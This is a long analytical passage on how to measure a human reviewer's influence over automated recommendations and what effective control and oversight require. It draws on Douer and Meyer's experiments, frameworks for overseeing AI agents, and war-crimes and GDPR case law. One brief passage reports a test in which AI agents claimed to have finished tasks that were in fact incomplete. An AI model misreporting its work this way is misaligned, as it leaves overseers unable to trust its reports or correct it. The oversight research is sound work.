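Douer and Meyer first applied their measure to a simplified weapon system. A machine classifies each object it detects as a target or not, and a human decides whether to engage. Both have imperfect evidence, because targets and other objects can produce the same readings. An observer's sensitivity is the distance, in standard deviations, between its average reading for targets and its average reading for other objects. Higher sensitivity means less overlap between the two sets of readings. For example, a quality-control system with a sensitivity of 1 might flag 69% of defective items and 31% of sound ones. With a sensitivity of 2.3, it would flag 87% and 13%.

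In the model, the human's share of influence falls as the machine becomes more sensitive and rises as the human does. The share is below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the human, and close to 0 when it is more than three times as sensitive. When the machine is less than a third as sensitive as the human, the human has nearly all the influence. When the two are equally sensitive, the human's share is about 40–60% if both are good and 60–80% if both are poor, because the human has little reason to defer to a poor machine.

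These figures assume an ideal human who knows exactly how good the machine is, has evidence that the machine lacks, combines the evidence perfectly, and weighs each kind of error as the machine's designers do. Even this human has a low share when the machine is much better, so a low share need not be a sign of laziness. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can mislead people about how much the human contributes.

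*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested whether real people behave this way by having 60 students at Tel Aviv University play factory inspectors. Each student saw rectangles on a screen, which stood for products, and accepted or rejected each one. Defective items tended to be longer than sound ones, but their lengths overlapped. A small square turned red or green to show an automated system's verdict, which was sometimes wrong. Students gained a point for each correct answer, lost a point for rejecting a sound item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

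The experimenters controlled the students' accuracy by changing how much the lengths overlapped. Half the students had a sensitivity of 1 and half had 2.3. Every student worked through 100 items with a weak system and 100 with an accurate one. The first 50 items with each system were mainly practice.

| Student's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
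| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The prediction failed badly in only one pairing. Students with poor evidence and an accurate system should have deferred almost completely, but they overrated their own judgement, and their share of the influence was nearly four times what the model predicted. Together with the system they reached a sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the coloured square.

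Across the six conditions in this experiment and a follow-up, the average measured shares correlated with the predictions at 0.98. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because a correlation can be very high when the predictions rise and fall with the measurements, even if one prediction is 34 percentage points off.

The students' ratings of their own role also closely followed their measured shares of the contribution, although the ratings depended most on how good the students thought the system was.

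The students in the laboratory had better conditions for checking than most office workers do. They learned after every item whether they had been right, whereas a benefits officer may never hear about a wrongful refusal. They also had a rectangle to look at each time. The experiment is good evidence about how people weigh a machine's advice against their own evidence, but it does not cover someone who signs without looking, as the officer did 900 times.

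### A coin, a careful reviewer and a single file

Extreme cases show more clearly what the entropy measure captures. Suppose other people sign the officer's batch, each in a different way. The system still makes 50 wrong recommendations, 25 refusals and 25 grants.

| How the signer decides | Recommendations reversed | Wrong decisions issued | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything unread | 0 | 50 | 0% |
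| Reads 100 files, as the officer did | 16 | 50 | 13% |
| Reads every file and is always right | 50 | 0 | 32% |
| Flips a coin for each file | About 500 | About 500 | 100% |
| Reverses every recommendation | 1,000 | 950 | 0% |

The coin-flipper gets a perfect score because knowing the recommendation doesn't help predict how the coin will land. The person who reverses every recommendation gets 0, despite changing every outcome, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the decision with certainty. Chockler and Halpern's measure would give all five signers a score of 1 on every file.

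The faultless reviewer's share can fall when the system improves, even if she works just as hard. If the agency buys a better system that makes only two mistakes in the batch, one wrong refusal and one wrong grant, she still judges every file independently and corrects both mistakes. But because she now agrees with the system on the other 998 files, her share drops from 32% to about 2%. If the system made no mistakes, her share would be 0, the same as for someone who signs everything unread.

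The measure therefore captures how much a person's decisions vary in ways that the recommendations do not predict. An agency can use it to check whether human review is changing anything. If the measure is near 0 over thousands of files, and nobody is systematically reversing the advice, issuing the recommendations directly would have produced almost the same decisions. But the measure cannot show whether the reviewers read the files, whether their changes were sensible, or whether they would have caught a serious failure had one occurred.

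It also cannot be applied to one decision, because entropy is calculated from a pattern of choices and a single case has none. A claimant whose benefit the agency has refused wants to know what the officer contributed to that refusal. Douer and Meyer addressed this problem in a 2023 paper that opens with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion in 2011 through a trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own risk systems, and the chief executive resigned. The managers' average influence over past warnings would not show how much they contributed on that occasion.

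For single cases, Douer and Meyer compare three estimates of the situation. One uses only the system's information, one uses only the human's, and one combines the two as well as possible. The human's share is high if the combined estimate is far from the system's and close to the human's. In their worked example, a system raises an alarm. The chance of a real problem is 72% based on the alarm alone, 1% based on the human's observations alone, and 8% based on both. The human's share is 79% on their scale.

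In the example, the human ignores the alarm and the problem turns out to be real. Douer and Meyer use a separate measure of how reasonable the action was, which compares its expected payoff with that of the best available choice. Ignoring the alarm was entirely reasonable given the information available, despite the outcome.

The careful reviewer does better on the single-case measure. If her own reading of a file supports the same estimate as the system's recommendation, she scores 0.5. An officer who signs without reading the file adds no information of her own and scores 0. The inputs are hard to obtain because, as Douer and Meyer acknowledge, observers usually see what a person did but not the probabilities the person had in mind. An agency investigating one refusal would at least need evidence that the officer had opened the file.

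### Influence before the file arrives

The officer can respond only to the recommendations she receives. Other people have already decided how readily the system recommends refusal, which options appear on her screen and what happens to files that nobody acts on.

Douer and Meyer's follow-up experiment shows how much a threshold can matter. Thirty students, all with poor evidence, did the inspection task with two automated systems. The systems were equally good at telling defective items from sound ones, but one had a much lower threshold for raising a red flag. It caught nearly every defect but also flagged 65% of the sound items. It raised red flags on about 80% of all items, compared with 43% for the other system. The students' measured share was 85% with the low-threshold system and 43% with the other, because they relied far less on a system that raised so many false alarms. Their abilities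 and role were the same in both cases, so the whole difference came from a threshold set in advance.

Suppose managers in the benefits office change the threshold so that the system recommends refusing 400 claims in the batch instead of 300. If the officer reads a random 100 files, about 90 of the 100 extra refusals will go out unread. Without opening any files, the managers will have changed more outcomes than she did with her 16 reversals.

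An entropy measure applied to this batch would assign the managers no influence, because the threshold was the same for every file and a cause that never varies cannot account for any variation in the results. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the influence a cause has, given how much it actually varies, from the influence it could have if someone varied it. Within the batch, the managers have only the second kind. Measuring it would require comparing batches processed under different thresholds, as Douer and Meyer compared their two systems.

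Chockler and Halpern's measure does detect the managers' influence. If they had left the threshold alone, the officer would have signed each of those 90 claims as a grant, so the managers score 1 on every refusal. Baum and Laux would say that a person who sets limits in advance and can revise them after seeing how the system behaves is on the loop in an "anticipatory" way, like a driver who adjusts how sensitive the emergency brake is. In their view, this person acts on the process and never becomes necessary to an individual decision. That is a reasonable way to sort roles, but it does not imply that the managers made no difference to the 90 claimants.

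Defaults can have an even larger effect. If the agency dropped the sign-off, it would have to choose what happens to files the officer does not read. It could let the recommendations take effect or grant every unread claim. If 300 refusals were recommended and the officer read a random 100 files, about 270 of the refusals would go unread, and whoever chose the default would determine the result for those people.

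The influence of the menu of options is harder to detect from results. If an officer's screen offers only "grant" and "refuse", the officer cannot ask a claimant for a missing document. The screen's designer has removed a possible outcome from every case, and counting reversals will not show this.

*When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) describes how an AI system's suggestions, clarifying questions and proposed alternatives can affect a user's goals and intermediate judgements long before there is a final product. The product alone then gives little indication of who contributed what, so some researchers trace influence through the whole exchange. The paper cites work by Kim and colleagues, who break a shared goal into specific requirements and follow each one through a conversation. Their findings suggest that AI may have limited influence on the overall direction but more on detailed requirements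 and small decisions, and that users do not always notice this influence.

Suppose an AI assistant drafts the questions that the benefits officer puts to a claimant. None of them covers a recent illness, so the illness never enters the file. The officer reads the file carefully, judges it for herself and agrees with the recommendation to refuse. Douer and Meyer's single-case measure could attribute half the information behind the decision to her, even though the assistant's questions determined what she could find in the file.

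## What effective control requires

The measures of causal influence ignore what a person is trying to achieve. On Douer and Meyer's measure, someone who decides each file by flipping a coin has more influence than a careful reviewer, but has no control over whether the decisions are right. Control is directed at a goal and continues when circumstances change. Almost anyone can keep a car in its lane on a dry, straight road, but a driver who controls the car could also do it in the rain or when a dog runs into the road.

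Saying that someone is "in control" means little without specifying what they control, because a person can control one thing and not another in the same job. The benefits officer could find her neighbour's file and refuse the claim, whatever the system recommended. She has much less control over whether the 1,000 decisions are correct, which is what the agency wants from her review.

### The control loop

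A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, turns the heating on or off, and then measures again. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Ze Shen Chin and colleagues call these steps sensing, decision-making and intervention. The process is a loop because each new measurement also shows what the last intervention did. The idea comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The decision-maker also needs a good model of what they are controlling to predict what an intervention will do.

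One missing requirement can be enough to lose control. Ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, making the readings unreliable, and the crew lost control of the aircraft. Before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in 1986, engineers correctly identified the risk that its seals would fail in the cold, but managers under schedule pressure decided to launch anyway. A truck driver who sees an obstacle and decides in time to brake will still hit it if the brakes fail.

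Mistakes persist if nobody observes the results. Chin and colleagues describe a bus company that uses data from its timetable app to decide which routes to cut, although elderly passengers may rarely use the app. If the company cuts a route they depend on, the app's data will show little sign of the harm.

The officer's loop lacks its first step, perceiving, on the 900 files she doesn't read. On the other 100, she perceives, chooses and acts, but does not observe the result. Unless somebody tells her which of her 16 reversals were mistakes, she is likely to make the same kind of mistake in the next batch.

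### Four requirements for being in control

Chin and colleagues think control requires four things, one of which is a working loop. They define control in terms of setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them. This excludes goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, and goals achieved by luck, such as winning the lottery.

The controller must first be able to set goals and change them. A tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport can take another route or book a later flight, but one who insists on the original route may miss the flight and lose the whole holiday. In the benefits office, if a new law changes who qualifies and nobody at the agency can change what the system looks for, the agency will keep applying the old rules.

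Besides a working loop, the controller needs enough different responses to deal with whatever may happen. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called this "requisite variety". A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may be too weak for a blizzard, and a powerful heater is little use if its thermostat takes only one reading a year. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system could do from what it will do in practice. A powerful heater may never use that power because of how somebody configured it. Similarly, the officer can reject any of the 1,000 recommendations, but she has time to judge only 100 of them sensibly.

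Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole wherever they affect its work. A delivery company depends on its drivers wanting to arrive on time, but it need not care whether they also want to learn the guitar. If the benefits agency wants accurate decisions but pays its officers a bonus for clearing files quickly, their goals conflict with the agency's in the work it depends on them to do.

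These requirements apply to organisations as well as people. The agency can be the controller, with the software and the officer as parts of the system it uses. The agency could have good control over accuracy even if the officer had little, provided other staff found and corrected the errors. Chin and colleagues add that nobody has absolute control, because any control loop can fail and no system can deal with every disturbance.

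### Four conditions for an effective overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) ask the narrower question of when a person supervising an AI system can be relied on to reduce its risks. They answer that the person needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to change the system's behaviour or its effects. An overseer has only a "pseudo-option" if the stop button doesn't work or if everyone in the workplace ignores their objections. Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and identify what would reduce it. The overseer doesn't need to know everything about the system.

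A person has self-control, in this sense, if they can choose any of the available courses of action and follow through. Severe lack of sleep can remove self-control, and so can the job itself. For example, watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles may be so uneventful that a normal person cannot help daydreaming. A person has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risks, with due regard for the people affected. Sterz and colleagues regard the first three conditions as enough for moral responsibility, so for them an effective overseer is a morally responsible one who also has fitting intentions.

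Time pressure can undermine several of these conditions at once. In the workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches such as looking for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops had only four small groups, and the findings are about participants' experience of the work, so they don't show which approach catches the most errors.

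The conditions may also affect one another. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The finding is about what people felt, but it suggests that removing an overseer's options can also weaken their confidence that they understand the situation.

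The two lists overlap, but each covers cases that the other handles poorly.

| Case | Chin and colleagues | Sterz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A stop button does nothing | The loop fails at intervention | No causal power |
| A monitor is too bored to pay attention | The loop fails at sensing | No self-control |
| A racist reviewer overrides high rankings for university applicants of colour | The reviewer has control; the university has a misaligned part | Intentions do not fit the role |
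| A good reviewer has ten times too many files | Too little variety | All four conditions can hold for each file she reads |
| The law changes and nobody can update the system's target | Nobody can reset the goal | Not covered directly, because the goal of reducing risk is fixed |

The racist reviewer shows why control alone is not enough for good oversight. He sets a goal and reliably achieves it, so he has plenty of control by Chin and colleagues' definition. We find a problem using their list only when we apply it to the university's control instead of his. Sterz and colleagues identify the problem immediately because they ask whether his intentions suit his job.

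Sterz and colleagues' list is less useful for assessing the benefits agency's workload. The officer could meet all four conditions on each of the 100 files she reads, and the other 900 would still go out unread. She arguably lacks epistemic access to the batch as a whole, but Sterz and colleagues don't specify how many files an effective overseer must be able to handle. They deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" vague because the right amount depends on the job. Applying Chin and colleagues' requirement of enough variety means considering the workload from the start.

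### Eight corrections and eight mistakes

The officer has influence over the batch, about 13% on Douer and Meyer's measure, but her review does not reduce the number of errors. She corrected eight of the system's errors but made eight of her own, so the final decisions contained as many errors as the system's recommendations.

The result hardly changes even if the agency cares more about wrongful refusals than about wrongful grants. Suppose all eight corrections were among the nine refusals that she turned into grants. Then the ninth was a new wrongful grant, and all seven grants that she turned into refusals were mistakes, so she removed eight wrongful refusals and added seven. However the corrections are divided, the net result is one fewer wrongful refusal and one more wrongful grant.

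An obvious remedy is to give her time to read every file. Whether that would help depends on how well she tells wrong recommendations from right ones. Let *q* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *h* the chance that she reverses a wrong one when she reads it, and *f* the chance that she reverses a right one. Each file she reads reduces the expected number of errors by

*qh* − (1 − *q*)*f*.

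Her reading helps only if this is above zero, which means that

*h*/*f* > (1 − *q*)/*q*.

With 5% of recommendations wrong, the right-hand side is 0.95/0.05, or 19. A reviewer must therefore be more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the system improved until only 1% were wrong, she would have to be more than 99 times as likely.

The officer falls short of this even on generous assumptions. Suppose the 100 files she read contained only the eight errors she caught. She also reversed 8 of the 92 correct recommendations, or 8.7%, so she was 11.5 times as likely to reverse a wrong recommendation as a correct one. She corrected as many errors as she created because 8% of the recommendations she read were wrong, compared with 5% in the whole batch. If she read all 1,000 files and reversed recommendations at the same rates, she would correct all 50 errors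 and create about 83 new ones, leaving more mistakes than if she had signed everything unread.

More time would help if it let her read each file more carefully, but reading more files in the same way would not. She needs better evidence about the claims or feedback on her past reversals.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and describes three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. A person can take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, detect its errors, or work with it so well that the two together do better than either alone. The officer and the system together made as many errors as the system alone, so they did not achieve the third. She may still be valuable for the first, because she could decide urgent claims by hand if the system broke down.

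One batch is also limited evidence of her control. Counting errors is one way to estimate that ability, but with only 16 reversals, she might make ten corrections and six mistakes next month without having become any better at the job.

### Control without intervention

Carter retells the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction and may never touch the controls. Frankfurt argues that the driver is still guiding the car because he is ready to adjust its course if necessary. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) builds on this idea to argue that a person's control over something makes it their action.

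Suppose the benefits agency has another officer who, like this driver, monitors without needing to intervene. She reads every file in a batch of 1,000, understands the rules well, and reverses nothing because every recommendation is correct. Her share of the influence is 0 on Douer and Meyer's measure. But if any recommendation had been wrong, she would have noticed and corrected it. She therefore has control, which the first officer lacks despite making 16 reversals.

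Chin and colleagues define being in control as an active state and say that a goal reached through inaction is a foregone conclusion. By that definition, if the car would have reached the bottom of the hill with the driver asleep, it is not obvious what he controlled.

The sun will rise whatever anybody does, but a car that nobody steers will arrive safely only if nothing gets in its way. Even if the road stays clear, the awake driver, unlike the sleeping one, could have dealt with a fallen branch. Chin and colleagues also allow that a controller can decide to do nothing and then go back to sensing. The awake driver keeps going through this loop, deciding each time to leave the wheel alone.

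An employer faces a harder problem, because he cannot tell from the attentive officer's decisions whether she read the files. Her attention may also fade. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system works reliably, it is rational for people to turn to other tasks, and that a long period without bad consequences can lead to "learned carelessness". Over several months, a monitor could lose control while her record stayed perfect.

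### Direct and indirect control

The attentive officer has direct control, because she examines each decision and can change it herself. People have indirect control when they steer an outcome through someone or something else. For example, a delivery company controls its trucks indirectly by choosing the routes, setting a schedule and perhaps offering drivers a bonus for arriving on time.

Direct control is hard to sustain over many decisions, especially when the system is usually right. The system's recommendation can also distort the reviewer's judgement. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a score indicating that a defendant is likely to reoffend and then pays more attention to facts that fit it. As partial remedies, they suggest using a tool to select the files most in need of review, or showing reviewers the recommendation only after they have made up their own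 minds. The second remedy would probably slow the benefits officer down, so she might read fewer than 100 files but judge them better.

Indirect control can achieve things that direct control cannot. A shepherd with a dog can move a whole flock without controlling each sheep at every moment. Chin and colleagues use this example to illustrate an idea from Di Nucci's *The Control Paradox* (2020). He observes that people often introduce a technology to improve their control over a task and then fear losing control to it. According to The Living Library, he applies the same idea to politics, where voters delegate power to representatives to improve democratic government, but many now feel disempowered.

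If Di Nucci is right, giving up control over details can increase control over the result. Chin and colleagues give the example of managers with a complex problem, who may get a worse solution if they dictate every step to their staff than if they leave them room to think. In the benefits office, officers who decided every claim by hand might leave hundreds of people waiting for months. The agency could gain control over waiting times by delegating routine claims to software.

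But someone who delegates a task may no longer know enough about it to tell whether it is going well, and may eventually lose the skill to take it back. The voters' complaint is a version of this worry, since many feel they can no longer steer the representatives they chose.

This objection shows that delegation increases control over a result only if the person who delegates still has a working feedback loop for that result. The shepherd can see where the flock is going and call the dog back. An agency that records waiting times but never checks the unread decisions has a loop only for waiting times. It may have gained control over waiting times and lost control over accuracy.

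*Gaining control by losing control* (2026), an economic model of delegation, also finds that the benefit depends on circumstances. When a project's first task requires little effort, a manager does best to stay closely involved, because a subordinate left alone may shirk. As the task requires more effort, stepping back becomes better, partly because a closely involved manager tends to put too much effort into it. Software does not shirk, so the agency's reason for staying involved is that the system may be wrong.

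An organisation can combine direct and indirect control. Gaube and colleagues recommend at least three layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one patient's AI-generated report, a system designer might check for declining accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer might order the hospital to retrain the model. The designer and the compliance officer can address patterns that the radiologist would probably miss in a single report.

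### Limits set in advance

AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, make direct control even harder. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine the head of a research group whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour, drafting replies, arranging meetings and declining minor requests. She would lose the benefit of the agent if she approved every action, but if she reviewed only overall patterns afterwards, she might discover a problem too late.

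Baum and colleagues propose that she exercise much of her control before the agent starts. She writes what they call a normative agenda, which sets out

- what the agent is meant to achieve,
- what it may and may not do,
- what it should take into account when the rules don't settle a case, and
- when it must stop and ask a human.

She later inspects what the agent did, revises the agenda and lets the agent continue. This is also a control loop, but each cycle covers many actions instead of one.

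Inspection matters because she cannot list in advance everything she cares about. Suppose the agent declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason. After a week she notices that it mostly turned away students, who tend to ask at short notice. She had not written down that supervising students was important to her, and no single refusal would have reminded her, but she can now add it to the agenda.

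She has control only if the agent's behaviour responds to what she writes. If she gives students priority in the agenda and the agent keeps declining them as before, she has only stated her wishes. Baum and colleagues therefore require that she be able to state her reasons in the agenda, compare the agent's behaviour with them, and make revisions that reliably reach the agent.

Managers at the benefits agency could set similar limits. They might send every borderline claim to an officer and stop any batch in which the system recommends refusing more than 35% of claims. If a faulty update led the system to recommend refusing 400 claims in a batch of 1,000, instead of the usual 300, the batch would stop before anyone signed it. The 35% limit would not catch 50 errors scattered through an ordinary batch, so the agency would still need other checks.

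Critics may say that such a scheme creates an illusion of control, because an organisation can write an agenda, keep inspection records and hold regular reviews without changing anything the agent does. Baum and colleagues concede this danger. They reply that their requirements make an ineffective scheme easier to recognise, but don't claim that the requirements prevent one. They also say that an organisation should not deploy a high-risk agent until it can meet the requirements for that agent.

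The reply is persuasive only if inspectors have evidence that does not come from the agent. Baum and colleagues cite a live test by other researchers in which agents reported finishing tasks, but the state of the computer system showed that the tasks were incomplete. An inspector who read only the reports would have thought the agents were following instructions.

### Had the recommendation been wrong

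A practical test of control is to ask what would have happened if the recommendation had been wrong. The wrong decision would have gone out with the officer's signature for each of the 900 files she did not read. The attentive officer would have stopped it. The head of the research group might have let one bad refusal through, noticed the pattern a week later and written to the students. She has some control, but how much depends on how quickly she notices and whether she can still repair the harm.

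An assessment of control should also consider what would have happened if the recommendation had been right. A reviewer who rejects everything would stop every error, but would also block every correct recommendation.

An agency can investigate both questions by planting invented claims with known answers among the real ones, some with wrong recommendations and others with right ones. If it planted 20 wrong recommendations at random and the officer read one file in ten, she would open about two of them and never see the rest, however good her judgement was. Among the files she opened, the agency could compare how often she reversed wrong recommendations with how often she reversed right ones, though it would need many more than 20 planted claims to estimate this well. Even then, the results would hold only for the kinds of error the agency had planted.

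## How courts tell control from title and influence

An agency can measure a reviewer's control by planting test claims, but a court usually has to work out what control someone had after the fact, using orders, records and witnesses. Judges have done this for prison camp commanders and, more recently, for banks that rely on credit scores. EU legislators have also written rules for the people who oversee AI systems, though the main ones do not apply yet.

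### The Čelebići camp

Under international criminal law, courts can hold a superior responsible for crimes that subordinates committed. This doctrine, called command responsibility, applies only if the superior had effective control over the subordinates, knew or had reason to know of their crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish the crimes.

The leading ruling on control is the ICTY's *Prosecutor v Zejnil Delalic, Zdravko Mucic, Hazim Delic and Esad Landžo* (2001), usually known as the Čelebići appeal. The ICTY was the United Nations tribunal for crimes committed in the former Yugoslavia. In 1992, Bosnian Muslim and Bosnian Croat forces took over villages around Konjic in central Bosnia and detained Bosnian Serbs in a former army facility, the Čelebići camp. Detainees were killed, tortured, sexually assaulted and beaten. The trial judges found that Mucić was the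 camp's commander.

Mucić objected that no document had appointed him. He argued that a commander without formal authority should be responsible only if his position was equivalent to that of an appointed one. The appeal judges held that the test is the "material ability" to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, with or without an appointment. Armed groups in many recent wars were put together quickly and had little paperwork. If courts required a formal letter of authority, they could not convict people who had exercised all the powers of a commander without one.

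Most of the evidence against Mucić concerned how people behaved. He arranged transfers of detainees, sorted them for release or further detention, and had the power to let prisoners go. His deputy told detainees that he was the commander. Some of the most useful evidence came from his own lawyers, who said that he had used his "limited" authority to forbid mistreatment, that discipline was far better when he was in the camp, and that offenders tried to hide their crimes from him. This suggests that he had control, since guards have little reason to hide their conduct from someone who can do nothing about it, though his lawyers may have meant to show that he was a decent man in a bad place.

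Zejnil Delalić had coordinated the Bosnian Muslim and Bosnian Croat forces in the area. The trial judges acquitted him, and the prosecution appealed, arguing that substantial influence should be enough for command responsibility. The appeal judges upheld the acquittal. They found too little support in state practice and earlier rulings for holding people criminally liable when their influence falls short of the ability to prevent or punish crimes. They also agreed with the trial judges that it would be unjust to punish people for the acts of others when the link of control is missing or too remote. The key passage is in IRMCT's *Effective control v. substantial influence*, part of a case-law database kept by the tribunal's successor.

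### What courts accept as evidence of control

Later judgments list what counts as evidence of control. Case Matrix Network's *The perpetrator had effective authority and control over the subordinates*, a digest of rulings, quotes the judges who tried the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić. They considered whether a superior could issue orders, whether people in fact followed them, and whether he could discipline, promote or dismiss people.

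Courts do not always require that a superior be able to punish anyone personally. In the Aleksovski case, the judges thought it enough that a civilian superior was expected, because of their position, to report crimes, and that those reports were likely to lead to an investigation or disciplinary action. But the power to call out a force is not enough. A Rwandan prefect named Bagambiki could call out gendarmes to keep order, but the judges at the United Nations tribunal for Rwanda found insufficient evidence that he had any control over how they behaved once deployed.

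In the trial of Radoslav Brđanin, a Bosnian Serb politician, the judges said that the capacity to sign orders indicates some authority, but that a court must also look at what the documents contained and whether anyone acted on them. The benefits officer easily meets the last requirement, because the agency acts on everything she signs, but the content of the 900 unread decisions came from the system.

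The tribunals' definition of "effective control" is narrower than the one given earlier, which includes being able to perceive what needs correcting. They define it as the power to prevent or punish, and treat knowledge as a separate requirement. By analogy, the officer would meet their test for effective control even for the 900 files she didn't read.

### Rank without control and influence without control

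Formal rank is still some evidence of control. The Čelebići judges said a court may presume that a person with formal power has effective control "unless proof to the contrary is produced". Taken literally, this could require an accused officer to prove that his troops did not obey him.

Appeal judges rejected that reading in two 2008 rulings, both excerpted in IRMCT's *Presumption of effective control*. In Hadžihasanović and Kubura, they said that the Čelebići ruling had not moved the burden of proof, which stays with the prosecution. In Orić, they acknowledged that their earlier language had not always been clear, and held that formal authority is "only some evidence" of effective control. The Rwanda tribunal's appeal judges had already said in the 2007 Nahimana case, excerpted in IRMCT's *De jure authority*, that formal authority is "neither necessary nor sufficient" to prove effective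 control.

Vidoje Blagojević commanded the Bratunac Brigade of the Bosnian Serb army. The trial judges found that he had formal authority over all its members, including an important officer named Momir Nikolić, but that he did not, in practice, have effective control over Nikolić. The appeal judges saw no contradiction between the two findings.

Dario Kordić, a civilian politician, had influence without control. The judges said he had "tremendous influence and power" in central Bosnia, and he sometimes issued orders to the Bosnian Croat army. But he was outside its command structure, and the judges found that he could neither prevent nor punish its crimes, so he was not responsible as a superior. He still received a 25-year sentence for his own part in planning, instigating and ordering crimes. A person who uses influence to bring about a crime may be guilty of doing so even if they could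 not control the people who carried it out.

The law sometimes expects people to do what they can in practice, even when they lack the formal authority to do it. In 1991, military police were guarding prisoners of war taken from the hospital in Vukovar, Croatia. Their commander, Mile Mrkšić, ordered them to withdraw, which ended the formal authority that another officer, Veselin Šljivančanin, had over them. The appeal judges held that Šljivančanin still had a duty to tell them to stay. The withdrawal order was illegal because it abandoned the prisoners, and the police might well have obeyed him.

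### When a credit score is the decision

Data protection lawyers face a different version of the problem, where a person or company formally makes a decision that a machine has already settled. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them and provides safeguards, or the person explicitly consents.

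In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) had to decide who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it told her the score and described its methods in general terms. It refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it weighted them, calling them trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

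The court found that all three conditions for applying Article 22 were met:

1. There was a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure", which the court considered broad enough to cover the result of a credit calculation.
2. It was based solely on automated processing, because SCHUFA's scoring was a form of automated profiling.
3. It significantly affected the person. The German court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

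The court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, because it would not have decided anything. The bank might have to explain, but it generally would not know how the score had been calculated. The applicant would be unable to get an explanation from either company, and companies could avoid Article 22 by dividing a decision between them. The court concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. Such scoring is prohibited unless an exception applies, even if nobody complains.

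Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this conclusion depends on a factual finding about how banks use the scores. The same score might not count as a decision if lenders treated it as one piece of evidence among several.

The benefits officer refused 291 of the 300 claims the system recommended refusing, or 97%, a figure much like the banks'. But agreement alone does not show whether she reviewed the files, so a court would need to know what she did before signing, such as whether she opened each one.

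SCHUFA's reasoning about divided decisions matters less in her office, since one agency runs the system and employs the officer. A claimant whose file was among the 900 could argue more simply that the decision was fully automated despite her signature. Guidelines adopted by EU data protection regulators in 2018 support this argument, saying that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a token human and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, similarly says that a decision escapes the prohibition if a person has the power to review the machine's result on its merits and change it, and "actually exercises that power". The claimant might still lose if a statute authorised the agency to automate its decisions and provided proper safeguards, including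 a way to have a person reconsider the case.

### Rulings after SCHUFA

A dispute in Austria resembles the officer's situation. The public employment service, the AMS, developed a system that estimated jobseekers' chances in the labour market. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's highest administrative court, the AMS said that it would use the estimates to choose suitable support and that job placement would not depend on them. The data protection authority banned the system in August 2020. A lower court sided with the AMS that December, but in 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the lower court's ruling and sent the case back.

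In September 2025 the lower court sided with the AMS again. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), it did so because advisers had full authority to decide and could override the system using other information. An ability to override is weaker evidence of control than a record of advisers using their own judgement. If advisers had formal authority to decide but nearly always followed the score without further thought, they would be in much the same position as SCHUFA's banks. The ruling had little practical effect. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the AMS had already had to delete the system's data, and the project is "definitively dead".

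An Austrian ruling has also limited how far SCHUFA reaches. A man had asked a credit agency for the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. A mail-order company had looked up his score in 2019, and a low score could lead it to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments. The lower court thought this possibility entitled him to an explanation. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) annulled that ruling in June because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a particular decision about him, let alone that the score had led to it. Someone who suspects that a score has counted against them may therefore have trouble finding out.

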